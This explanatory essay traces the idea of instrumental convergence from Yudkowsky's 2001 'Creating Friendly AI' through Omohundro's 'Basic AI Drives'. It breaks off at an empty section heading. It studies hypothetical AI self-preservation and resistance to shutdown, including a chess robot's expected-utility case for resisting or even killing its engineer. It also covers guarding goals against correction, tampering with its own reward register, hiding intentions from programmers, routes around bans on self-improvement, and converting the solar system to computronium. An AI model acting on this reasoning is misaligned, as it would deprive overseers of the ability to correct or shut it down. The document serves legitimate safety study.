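# Selfishness and instrumental convergence in AI risk thinking, from Creating Friendly AI (2001) to today

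## The background: evolved motives, final goals and instrumental goals

Much of the thinking about risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on whether an AI that nobody made selfish would still act to protect itself and gather resources. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued that selfishness is an evolved human trait, which an AI would lack unless someone put it there. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Whether these answers conflict depends on what "selfish" means, and the terms needed to work that out come partly from the theory of goals and partly from evolutionary biology.

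The main texts are these:

- 2001: *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length design document by Yudkowsky.
- 2008: *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper by Omohundro.
- 2012: *The Superintelligent Will*, a journal article by Bostrom.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. Yudkowsky calls these "supergoals" and "subgoals" and illustrates them with a trip to work. A commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job to make money. The commuter doesn't want an open car door for its own sake, and after losing the keys would take the train instead, still wanting to get to work. Money is usually instrumental too, so the chain continues until it reaches something the person wants for no further reason.

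Yudkowsky works through the arithmetic of this relation for a made-up choice. Suppose a mind rates the results of doing A at 23.75 and the results of not doing A at 8.94, so that doing A is worth 14.81 more. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then, all else being equal, E is worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's results then becomes less desirable and A's rating drops to 19, the advantage of A shrinks to 10.06 and the value of E to 8.35. E's value falls even though E itself hasn't changed, because all of that value comes from A.

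An agent with unlimited computing power would not need instrumental goals, because it could judge each possible action directly by its expected effect on its final goals. Real agents don't have that much computing power, so they keep instrumental goals as a kind of stored calculation. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program, counted pieces because it could not search every game to the end, although pieces matter in chess only because they help a player win. A player who understands this will give up a queen to force checkmate.

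Yudkowsky does not claim that this tidy picture fits people very well. He says a person's final goals could be located in their stated philosophy, in their emotions, or in pleasure and pain, depending on how one looks, and he calls the arrangement a "godawful mess". The distinction is clearest in a system that someone designs with it in mind.

### Two senses of "selfish"

In the 2001 argument, "selfish" describes an observer-centred goal system, meaning a set of final goals built around the agent's own welfare or survival. This is broader than the word's everyday use as a criticism, since even a kind and generous person has such goals if she wants to go on living and minds her own toothache more than a stranger's.

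An agent can also look after itself because doing so serves another goal. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets distracted while crossing a room, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. It can reason that more stress would worsen the fracture, that a worse fracture would make it harder to cross other rooms, and that crossing rooms serves its goals. So it walks carefully and gets the toe repaired, without needing to feel pain or care about itself. Elsewhere he calls such self-favouring behaviour "pseudoselfish", meaning that the agent adopts it as an instrumental goal.

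The two agents would be hard to tell apart by their behavior, since both limp. They may differ when running on the broken toe, and ruining the foot, would achieve the final goal better than protecting the foot. An agent whose self-care is purely instrumental would then run, while one that values its body for its own sake would have to weigh the damage against the goal. The opening question is therefore two questions, one about what an AI would value and one about how it would behave, and a "no" to one is compatible, at least on its face, with a "yes" to the other.

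### Complex functional adaptations

Yudkowsky's account of where observer-centred goals come from draws on evolutionary psychology. In the introduction to their collection *The Adapted Mind*, Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992) describe this field as psychology informed by evolutionary biology. Yudkowsky's reading list recommends the collection and singles out another chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992). Tooby and Cosmides attack the view that the mind is a general-purpose learning device that gets all its content from culture, and in doing so they explain how natural selection builds complicated things.

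Organisms reproduce by copying themselves, and the copying sometimes goes wrong. Most errors do damage, but a few happen to make the altered design reproduce faster. Such a design spreads until it has replaced its rivals, and the next beneficial error then modifies this new standard design. The parts of one body mostly reproduce together or fail together, so selection favours parts that work well with those already there and, over many rounds, produces a coordinated organism.

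The standard example is the eye. It has a transparent cornea, an iris that widens or narrows the pupil, a lens that changes shape to focus at different distances, a retina where the image falls, specialised cells that turn light into electrical signals, and a nerve that carries the signals to the parts of the brain that analyse them. The parts depend on one another and on the properties of light. Selection could start with a cell that happened to be sensitive to light and keep each change that improved on the last. Tooby and Cosmides report that eyes have evolved independently over 40 times. Other evolutionary processes can also change a species, as when a useless mutation spreads by luck, but they do not favour changes that work better, so they are extremely unlikely to assemble an eye.

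A complex functional adaptation is a trait with many interacting parts that natural selection built up because it served reproduction. Such traits take a long time to evolve, for two reasons. First, evolution has to modify what already exists and cannot start from scratch. Tooby and Cosmides compare a lineage to a ship that never reaches dry dock, so its crew must replace it plank by plank while it stays afloat. Second, the same problem has to recur across many generations, because a selection pressure that lasts for only a few disappears or reverses before a complex solution can accumulate.

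Some traits are by-products of others. Bones are white because the calcium salts that make them hard happen to be white, and selection never favoured the colour. Self-concern might conceivably be a by-product of intelligence in the same way. If so, an intelligent machine could have it without any history of selection. Yudkowsky rejects this possibility because he thinks selfishness is too intricate to get into a design by accident.

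Selection also produces designs for a narrower range of purposes than engineering does. The adaptations of wild organisms promote, roughly, the reproduction of the individual and its relatives. According to a formula the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave in 1964, a tendency to help a relative has an evolutionary advantage when C < r × B, where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproduction, and r is the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. For full siblings r is one half, so the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. For first cousins r is one eighth, so the gain must be more than eight times the loss. On this account, even evolved generosity is centred on the individual, and benefits to others are discounted.

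Evolution gave people more immediate goals than reproducing as much as possible, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. *Creating Friendly AI* approvingly quotes Tooby and Cosmides, who call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Someone who salts her eggs does so because she likes salt, not to have more descendants. She likes it because salt was useful to her ancestors and not always available. Self-preservation also spread because it led to offspring, but people want to live and feel no need for a further reason. Motives that evolved as means to reproduction have thus become final goals for individuals.

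Scholars dispute how much this kind of explanation can account for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "Untestability and Story Telling" among the objections to the field, along with genetic determinism and psychological inadequacy. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the original storytelling charge, complaining that one can invent an adaptive tale for any trait after the fact. Tooby and Cosmides reply that an explanation is not after the fact if researchers discovered the fact only because the theory predicted it, and that biology has thousands of such cases. Lewontin also suggested that human thinking may be a side effect of a brain that grew large for other reasons. Tooby and Cosmides cite the eye as a counterexample to any general claim that selection does not organise minds, since an eye does no mechanical or chemical work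 for the body and exists to process information.

That seems right, but the argument about AI needs more. By their own account, perception was the only part of psychology that anyone had studied in depth this way for decades, and language was the only other well-developed human case. They do cite findings on motives, including sexual jealousy and the aversion to sex with people one grew up with. But in 1992 the idea that self-concern is machinery as intricate as the eye was an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The claim that such intricate machinery does not arise by chance is much harder to dispute.

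Selection is the only known source of complex function in wild organisms, but people also design complex machines, and Tooby and Cosmides say in their chapter that Darwin's logic would apply equally to self-reproducing robots. An AI might therefore acquire self-regarding goals because an engineer built them in, or because copies of it multiplied with variations and competed. The argument that an AI will not be selfish because selfishness is a product of evolution holds only if neither of these things has happened.

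### The setting in 2001

Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. It meant to build an AI itself and to persuade other projects to adopt its approach, so long stretches of the document read like an engineering proposal.

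Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose final goals make it benefit humans and not harm them. He capitalizes "Friendly" because it is a technical term. It describes how the system acts once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and does not imply that the designers have copied the human instinct for friendship. He also rules out any safeguard that relies on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because he thinks it might work for a while but would then fail completely.

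Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve its own code. A wiki summary of the text on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists the defining features of a seed AI as self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps the system make the next. Yudkowsky expected a single such system to reach superintelligence and then develop nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at very small scales, which would give it nearly absolute physical power over the world. He thought this was the most likely course of events and also the right one to plan for, much as a bridge designer plans for ten times the expected traffic. In his planning case, the system reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, and nobody can count on being able to shut it down. Nothing outside the machine then restrains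 it, so the outcome depends on its goals.

People who discussed such machines at the time often assumed they knew the answer. The preface to *Creating Friendly AI* observes that fiction writers had cast AIs as enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray, or comrades whose affection might or might not last, and it traces all these stories to human social instincts. It refers to the villains of *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix*, and a later list of film clichés includes the evil AI that feels a need to justify itself to humans in speeches.

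People on futurist mailing lists, whose questions over the years supplied the document's FAQ, gave more theoretical versions of the same expectation. Yudkowsky outlines a conversation he says he kept having, in which the other person names something only a human would want, points out that it is sometimes useful, and concludes that an AI will make it an instinct. He also reports a frequent, stronger objection that any superintelligence, whatever its origin, will maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain because that is the only rational thing to do. If that were true, Friendly AI would be impossible, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would end up serving itself whatever its designers had made it care about.

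## Convergent subgoals in the same 2001 text

Yudkowsky expected a wide range of superintelligences to protect themselves, though he denied that every superintelligence would end up serving itself. Section 5.2.7.1 of *Creating Friendly AI*, titled "Convergent Subgoals", describes convergent instrumental goals, which suit many final goals and so "will pop up even if not designed". His examples include survival, self-improvement and the conversion of the solar system into computers. He published them seven years before Omohundro's paper.

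People discussing Friendly AI often suggested that some dangerous trait would simply "emerge" in a machine without anyone designing it. Yudkowsky disliked this argument because it could be used to predict any trait, including ones that natural selection took ages to build. He writes that anyone who makes such a prediction needs to provide "a specific, concrete scenario", and convergent instrumental goals are his own attempt at one. These goals can arise without a history of selection, in a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them. Such a system can work out that staying in operation would help it reach its goals, much as a commuter works out that getting to work requires opening the car door.

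### Effectiveness and survival

The most obvious convergent subgoal, according to Yudkowsky, is the "acquisition of personal effectiveness". Faster hardware would help an AI whether it designs vaccines or composes music. Humans seek effectiveness too, but he thinks evolution distorted this drive. People prefer power they can use for any purpose, such as Rockefeller's fortune, to power that depends on a cause, such as Gandhi's or Martin Luther King's. An idealist may therefore accumulate money or influence at the expense of the cause they were meant to serve, usually without noticing. Yudkowsky calls this "a strictly evolved bias". He expects a Friendly AI to seek any power that helps its final goals, to stop wanting it once it no longer helps, and to feel no temptation towards power that would damage those goals.

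Yudkowsky treats even personal effectiveness as a special case of a broader subgoal. He argues that a "generic goal system", meaning a goal-seeking system whose goals are left unspecified, aims for a future that contains an effective entity with the same goals. It can rate any candidate by how effective the candidate is and how well the candidate's goals match its own. The system already has the right goals, so keeping itself in existence is a simple way to get a good match, and making itself more capable is a simple way to get more effectiveness. But Yudkowsky writes that "personal continuity doesn't enter into it", so an entity with the same goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do as well.

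This distinguishes instrumental survival from selfishness more clearly than the broken toe did. Suppose the visitor from Aldebaran is more capable than the original machine, and there is only enough power to run one of them. The original machine would lose nothing, by its own standards, by handing over the work and shutting down. Most people would refuse the equivalent offer, even if the stranger shared their outlook, because they want to go on living themselves.

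The Aldebaran example describes a difference in what machines value, but that difference may rarely affect how they behave. Visitors with identical goals are scarce, and a machine would have to be sure that a newcomer's goals matched its own. The nearest candidate it could rely on to pursue those goals is nearly always itself or a copy. An engineer who tried to switch it off without offering a suitable replacement would therefore meet the same resistance as from a selfish machine.

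### Goals to work with and goals to avoid

Yudkowsky sorts convergent instrumental goals by whether a designer should welcome them. He welcomes self-enhancement, curiosity and whatever would serve the function of a human sense of beauty. An AI can be curious without having curiosity as a final goal. If exploring tends to be useful in ways that nobody can foresee, the AI has an instrumental reason to explore even when it has no particular benefit in mind.

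Yudkowsky wants designers to avoid two other subgoals. One is goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its final goals from being changed. This follows from the account of survival, since a future self with different goals would be a poor match for the present system. Yudkowsky objects to it because he wants an AI that can correct its programmers' moral mistakes and grow wiser than they were, which it couldn't do if it kept its original goals word for word.

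Yudkowsky's remedy is to change what the AI tries to protect. The AI would treat its stated goals as a possibly wrong description of something outside itself. It would then want the description to be true, which would give it a reason to correct errors. In a related design, the AI also checks whether its goals came about in a valid way, so that it could reject one introduced by an error. Neither design would make the AI accept every change. A self-modifying AI could make itself hostile, he says, just as Gandhi could have decided to be evil, but Gandhi cared about people and could see that they would be hurt. A Friendly AI would likewise need a reason to change its goals, and it would judge that reason by its current goals.

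The other goal to avoid is the "destructive conversion of human bodies into computronium", which is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. If an AI can fulfil its final goal more completely with vast computing power or physical machinery, it has a reason to convert all the matter in the solar system, including people. Yudkowsky notes that the extra fulfilment from total conversion "may be extremely minor", but that conversion is still desirable if the AI's goals don't account for what is already there.

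### Where convergence stops

Yudkowsky points out that the claim about survival assumes a final goal that needs "constant tending and supervision", or one that an AI can at least fulfil better by continuing to exist. Running a city's traffic is such a goal, because there will be more cars tomorrow.

A "once-off" goal is different because no later event can undo it once it is achieved. If an AI's only goal is to have rung a certain bell at least once, it has no further use for its own existence after ringing it. In a footnote Yudkowsky wonders what such a machine would do next. Every available action would now have a value of zero, so the AI could no longer choose by comparing them. It might go quiet, or it might act at random, in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". It might also update itself incompletely and carry on with an instrumental goal that no longer had a purpose,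 which could include defending itself.

Yudkowsky also notes that a mind with the explicit final goal of ending its own existence will not adopt survival as an instrumental goal, even if most other minds do. In his view, the fact that an instrumental goal suits most final goals across the range of possible minds "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". He suspects there is a theorem that any concrete final goal will also need some instrumental goals that are not convergent. For example, an AI that wants to prove something about prime numbers has to learn number theory, which doesn't help with most other goals. He doesn't prove the theorem, and says only that the result probably holds for the vast majority of goals.

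Recent critics of the instrumental convergence thesis have argued for similar limits, but the two exceptions in the 2001 text are fairly weak as safeguards. Few people would pay for a machine whose purpose is to destroy itself. A once-off goal removes the reason to survive only after the AI has achieved it, and until then the AI has the usual reasons to keep operating and gather resources. This hardly matters when the goal is to ring a bell, which takes a second, but it matters a good deal when the task is very hard, as proving a theorem can be, and that is plausibly a once-off goal too.

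### Whether a means can become an end

An AI that protected itself only as a means to other goals would become selfish in the 2001 sense if self-protection somehow became a final goal. Yudkowsky says people probably ask him "What happens if subgoals overthrow the supergoals?" more often than any other question.

His basic answer is that an instrumental goal amounts to a prediction that some action will lead to the final goal, so it is hardly a separate thing that could overthrow that goal. When the prediction fails, the system no longer has a reason to take the action. If it kept taking the action anyway, it would have a bug, and a seed AI could find the bug and would want to fix it.

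The people who asked often replied that an instinct is more efficient than working everything out afresh, so an AI would give itself a survival instinct to save time. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of brains, which have about 100 trillion synapses running at 200 hertz, but not of a machine with thirty-two processors running at 2 gigahertz. The machine could rerun the reasoning almost as quickly as it could consult an instinct. An instinct is dangerous because it operates whether or not it suits the occasion. The AI would consider that a drawback by its own standards, and a Friendly AI would not accept a catastrophe in exchange for a tiny gain in speed.

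Habit is a more plausible route, since a system might practise a behaviour so often that it continued in the wrong circumstances. Yudkowsky observes that people who raise this worry nearly always choose a familiar human habit, such as personal survival, and he suggests testing the idea on an error that no human would make. In his example, a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One evening the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to starting with a six, answers "Six-thirteen PM". Put this way, the failure looks like an ordinary malfunction that the AI would want to prevent, and Yudkowsky expects smaller errors of the same sort to appear long before a disastrous one.

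He allows one serious exception, again in a footnote. If habit affects the decisions by which an AI modifies its own goals, the result is "a genuine scenario for catastrophic failure of Friendliness", and he recommends that the AI always check such decisions deliberately. The exception shows how much his answer depends on the AI's design. His answer is convincing for a machine that can trace every instrumental goal back to a final one, but it doesn't show that every sufficiently intelligent system would be built that way.

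### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In the best-known example in this part of the document, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power would help with the proof, so the AI converts the whole solar system into computronium, and everyone on Earth dies as a result. Yudkowsky calls this a "subgoal stomp", in which an instrumental goal damages a final goal, and describes two ways it could happen.

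In one version, the AI has good final goals but plans badly. A Friendly AI would be working on the problem because a person had asked it to and its goal was to fulfil people's requests. Killing that person would defeat this goal, so Yudkowsky compares the mistake to putting on shoes before socks. The AI could make this mistake if it did not look far enough ahead or know enough to see that people would mind. He suggests simple warning rules, such as one that counts the grams of matter a plan would affect and makes the AI think harder when the number is large. He also argues that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that this was unfriendly, and that if AIs were prone to such mistakes, researchers would see many harmless ones in the laboratory first.

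In the other version, someone has made solving the Riemann Hypothesis a final goal of the AI, perhaps the only one. Yudkowsky says this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want the proof for a reason, and they want it less than they want to stay alive. If the AI is given the task without the reason, its goal doesn't require anyone to be alive to read the proof.

He admits, however, that subtler forms of the same error are common, and that they come from people worried about controlling AI. These people take something they want only as a means and propose making it an absolute command, because a command with no conditions seems to leave no loopholes. This makes some sense among humans, since people with flexible principles tend to find an exception whenever they need one. But for an AI, an absolute command leaves out the information about what the command was for, so an attempt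 to make the AI safer can cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

His reassurances about bad planning don't apply to an AI with the wrong final goal. Such an AI makes no error when it dismantles the solar system, so greater intelligence would only help it do so. Laboratory testing might not reveal the problem, because a version that couldn't take over planets would just work on the proof, which is what its makers wanted to see.

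A somewhat more capable version might have a reason to hide its intentions. Yudkowsky comes close to this point elsewhere in the document, when he proposes a rule that an AI should never conceal its thoughts from its programmers. He says that if a young AI wants to avoid discovery because the programmers would panic and rewrite it, its Friendliness has already failed catastrophically. He also concedes that such an AI probably wouldn't care about its rules. His expectation of early warnings is therefore reasonable for honest mistakes but much weaker for an AI that hides its intentions, which would do the most harm.

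### "Not a killer problem"

Yudkowsky says that a wide range of final goals would lead an AI to take human bodies apart, but he concludes that convergent instrumental goals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". His reason is that, under the arithmetic of goals described earlier, an instrumental goal cannot override the final goals it serves.

Let *g* be how much better an AI could fulfil its final goals by converting the solar system, and let *c* be the harm the conversion would do, measured by those same goals. The AI converts the solar system if *g* > *c*. Suppose it cares only about having a correct proof, and that one data centre would make it 99.99% certain of the proof, while the whole solar system would make it 99.999% certain. Then *g* is only 0.009 percentage points, but the AI still goes ahead because *c* is zero, since its goals don't include people's welfare. For a Friendly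 AI with the same task, *c* includes the death of everyone alive (six billion people, in Yudkowsky's text), which far outweighs any gain in certainty about a theorem.

The same reasoning explains why he feared a failed Friendly AI so much. If something corrupts the final goals and *c* falls to zero, the AI could kill people without hating them. He gives the convergence of this goal as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligent AI is Friendly. The convergence also lets him predict roughly how a failed AI would behave without knowing which goals it ended up with.

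He also finds practical uses for convergence. Designers do not need to build in a drive towards self-improvement, because a Friendly AI will see that improving itself helps people. Designers can also use a list of convergent goals to see where a young AI may need extra rules, since the AI might notice the benefits of some drastic action before it is intelligent enough to foresee the harm.

The reply is valid, but it depends on *c* being large, which is true only if the AI's final goals already contain what humans value. A general instruction to protect people may not be enough. An AI that gave great weight to human lives and none to human freedom would not dismantle anybody, but it could confine people wherever they were least in the way. If the goals leave something out, the AI can use it as raw material or sacrifice it, and it has the usual convergent reasons to do so.

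Yudkowsky did not think programmers could write a complete list of human values, and he wanted the AI to acquire the judgement that people use. He remarks that when sceptics bring up the Riemann example, everyone in the audience knows at once that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. People evidently have the knowledge needed to rule it out, and if someone could build an AI that fully understood that knowledge, they might not need to compromise on the design.

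But understanding would not be enough, because the proof-seeking machine might predict every human objection perfectly and still have no reason to act on any of them. Yudkowsky accepts this when he writes that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." His confidence about convergent goals should therefore be no stronger than his confidence that the designers can give an AI the right final goals and that it will keep them through any number of self-modifications. In much of the rest of the document, he tries to show how they might achieve this. If that attempt fails, the section on convergent subgoals describes what to expect.

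### Earlier statements of the idea

Yudkowsky introduces the Riemann example as a variant of one of the failures people asked about most often, which suggests that something like it was already in circulation. Later accounts often credit it to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the evidence for this is thin. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky in slightly different words. The entry also isn't independent of the 2001 text. In its revision history on LessWrong, a sister site, an editor wrote that they were adding the article to link to it from an updated version of *Creating Friendly AI*.

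Better evidence comes from the engineer Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report on using superintelligent systems safely. Drexler recalls a conversation about hierarchies of goals, from around 1990, with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. The chess example matches the Riemann example except for the choice of problem, since both combine a harmless intellectual task with unlimited use of computing power. However, this is one man's memory of a conversation some 25 years earlier, and it doesn't show that Minsky ever used the Riemann Hypothesis.

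Minsky (1984) had already raised a related worry in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to *True Names*, a novel by Vernor Vinge. He warns that people who let a servant, human or machine, choose the means may find out too late that it has misinterpreted their goals, as in the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He thinks the greatest risk would come from goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. The slightest carelessness in their design could lead them to "place their goals ahead of ours". His fictional examples include Arthur C. Clarke's HAL and robots that protect people from themselves.

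Minsky's 1984 warning is about misread wishes and runaway self-improvement, and he doesn't argue there that machines with unrelated goals would seek the same resources. The chess remark does go from a harmless goal to a limitless demand for computers, but it covers only one goal. *Creating Friendly AI* states the general claim, that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, along with its exceptions. Earlier general statements may well exist, since people were often asking Yudkowsky the question by then.

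## Omohundro's case that almost any goal leads to self-protection and resource seeking

Omohundro (2007) devoted a paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, to the general claim. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could rewrite itself, and he wanted to know whether anyone could predict how such software would behave after many rewrites. He argues that self-improvement pushes very different systems towards the same design, the rational agent of economic theory, and that such agents tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He presented the argument in September 2007 at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, whose advisory board he sat on.

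*The Basic AI Drives*, the shorter and better-known version, followed in early 2008. Omohundro (2008) begins by asking what harm could come from a robot that plays chess. He answers that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they help it play chess, even though nobody had programmed it to do them.

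In the abstract he posted for *The Basic AI Drives* before the conference, Omohundro (2007) calls such tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He often says that an AI "wants" something or feels a pressure, but his argument holds even if the machine has no urges, as long as some actions score higher than others by its own standards.

### Expected utility

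In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. His definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The formal version of this definition comes from economics. An agent has a utility function *U*, which gives every possible future a number, and a set of probabilities *P*, which represent its beliefs about what would follow from each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each future is:

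EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(future | *a*) × *U*(future)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro suggests that for a chess program, *U* could be the number of games it wins in a given future. Suppose the program can either enter a tournament, with an even chance of winning 40 games or 20, or play a weaker opponent and win 25 games for certain. It enters the tournament, because the expected number of wins there is 30.

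The agent stores its beliefs, *P*, separately from its preferences, *U*. Learning changes only *P*, so a chess program could learn a great deal about people without coming to value anything except chess.

### Self-improvement

An improvement to a system's own software helps with every later task, while most actions help with only one. Suppose a chess program wins 60% of its games and has time for 100,000 more. If it spends the time of 1,000 games rewriting its search method and then wins 70% of the remaining 99,000, it finishes with 69,300 wins instead of 60,000. The more games it has time for, the longer it can spend on rewriting and still win more games overall.

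A bad rewrite would also affect everything the system did afterwards. If the rewrite accidentally changed the system's goals, the system might spend the rest of its existence working toward something it doesn't currently value. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before they change anything, and to state their goals explicitly so that later versions keep pursuing them.

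Omohundro thinks a capable system would treat a ban on self-improvement as another problem to solve. If it couldn't edit its own code, it might write a second program, or run improved code in a layer on top of the old code. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) adds that it could hire outsiders. An aversion to changing its own code would leave these routes open. An aversion to improvement by any route would close them, but someone would first have to define improvement well enough to cover routes nobody had thought of.

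### Rationality and the three cities

Omohundro then argues that self-improving systems will come to approximate the rational agent of economics, whatever their initial design. His argument starts from what he calls vulnerabilities, which are ways a system can lose resources and get nothing it values in return.

In Omohundro's simplest example, an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Starting in Palo Alto, it therefore drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. If each leg costs $5 in fuel, the agent has spent $15 to end up where it began, and it has the same reason to make the trip again.

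An agent with a utility function can't get into this loop. To have the first two preferences, it must give Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco and San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto. The third preference requires Palo Alto's number to be higher than Berkeley's, which is impossible.

An agent can also lose through inconsistent probabilities. Economists use the term "Dutch bet" for a set of bets that an agent willingly accepts even though it is certain to lose overall. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a roulette ball lands on red, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ball lands anywhere else. Its probabilities add up to 120%, so a bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

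The expected utility theorem generalises these examples. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first version in the 1940s, and later economists and statisticians extended it to cases where nobody knows the objective probabilities. In Omohundro's version, an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximises expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The original proofs began with axioms of rational choice. Omohundro recast the argument in terms of losses because an AI with a complicated history might not obey those axioms but would have a reason to stop wasting its resources.

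Evolution and markets also push agents towards rationality, but much less thoroughly. Omohundro remembers a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring and the behaviour would have disappeared. Similarly, a trader with a foolish betting habit loses money only once somebody notices the habit and bets against it.

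Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting now. A self-improving AI could look for weaknesses in its own design that no rival had found yet, and it would have a reason to fix them if the repair didn't take too many resources. So Omohundro expects the economists' model of a rational agent to describe AIs better than it describes people, who reason well mainly in situations their ancestors often faced.

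### Preserving the utility function

An agent uses its present utility function to judge any proposal to change that function. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 games of chess if it stays the same, and 5,000 games of each if it changes. Checkers games have no value under its present utility function, so by that measure it would lose half of what it values. The robot would be satisfied after the change, but it has to decide beforehand, using the utility function it has now. Omohundro expects such systems to guard their utility functions closely, for instance by storing copies in safe places.

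He allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a machine has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world:

- A utility function can refer to itself. If an agent values the total time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best to replace the function it has.
- The function may take up a lot of memory. The agent might then delete parts that it never expects to use.
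- An agent may gain from making a threat that others believe. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on the paper.

He considers the first two unlikely in practice, but the third could matter wherever agents are in conflict. Suppose an agent would lose 10 units of utility by punishing an attacker and gain nothing, since the attack would already be over. A rival that knew this would ignore any threat to retaliate. If the agent gave itself a new goal that made revenge worth 20 units, and let the rival inspect the change, the threat would become believable and might prevent the attack, which would serve the agent's original goals. But if the rival attacked anyway, the agent would carry out the punishment and lose the 10 units.

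By 2013 Omohundro had added more ordinary cases in which a system might change its goals. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Each does this to preserve part of what it values. Systems therefore strongly prefer to keep their goals, but a large enough offer or threat can outweigh that preference.

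### Counterfeit utility

An agent that measures its own success might interfere with the measurement. Omohundro compares this to experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains kept pressing a lever and refused food and sex. A chess robot would store the number of games it has won in its memory. If its goal is to make that stored number as large as possible, it can write in a larger one and stop playing chess.

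If the robot's goal is to win actual games, it would gain nothing by changing the register that counts its wins. It would have a reason to protect the register, since a false count would mislead it about its performance. Omohundro concludes that the robot's behavior depends on how the designer formulates the utility function, and he recommends defining that function in terms of what should happen in the world.

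This works if the designer can specify what should happen, as in chess, where the rules define a win exactly. But someone who wants a machine to make people happy may have only a measure of happiness, such as survey answers, and a machine whose goal is good answers can tamper with the survey. A machine that cheats could still be harmful, because it would have a reason to stop anyone from resetting its register.

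### Self-protection

Suppose an engineer is about to switch the chess robot off for good, and that it would win 10,000 more games if it stayed on. If it does nothing, it can expect no more wins. If it resists with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, it can expect 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 wins. Even a one-in-a-million chance gives it an expected 0.01 wins, which is more than none, so the robot resists.

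In Omohundro's 2013 version, the robot also has a reason to stop the engineer permanently if it expects the engineer to keep trying to unplug it. Its utility function counts only chess wins, so it gives murder no negative weight.

In this example, a failed attempt leaves the robot no worse off than complying, because complying gives it a score of zero and its score can't fall below that. Even if the engineer threatened to melt it down afterwards, the calculation would be the same.

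The result changes when resisting can leave the robot worse off than complying. Suppose the engineer only wants to switch the robot off overnight for a repair, after which it would win 9,900 games, but will scrap it if it resists and fails. Resisting now wins more games on average only if 10,000 × *p* is greater than 9,900, where *p* is the chance of success, so the robot would need to be more than 99% sure of succeeding. If the repair would improve its play enough to win 12,000 games, it should comply whatever its chances.

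A designer could also add a penalty for resistance to the utility function. If the robot loses 50 points whenever it resists, it will resist only when its chance of success is above 0.5%. A penalty of more than 10,000 points would prevent resistance altogether, provided that the robot never expected to win more than 10,000 games and the designer's definition of resistance covered everything it might try.

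Whether an agent protects itself also depends on how it scores outcomes. Omohundro says that for most agents the futures in which they die have the lowest possible utility, which is true of a robot that counts only its wins. But a robot that subtracted its losses from its wins, and expected to lose most of its games, would expect a higher score if it were switched off.

None of this gives the robot a final goal of staying alive. If it could win more games by replacing itself with copies, it would have a reason to do so. Omohundro still expects a system with copies to protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

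### Acquiring and using resources

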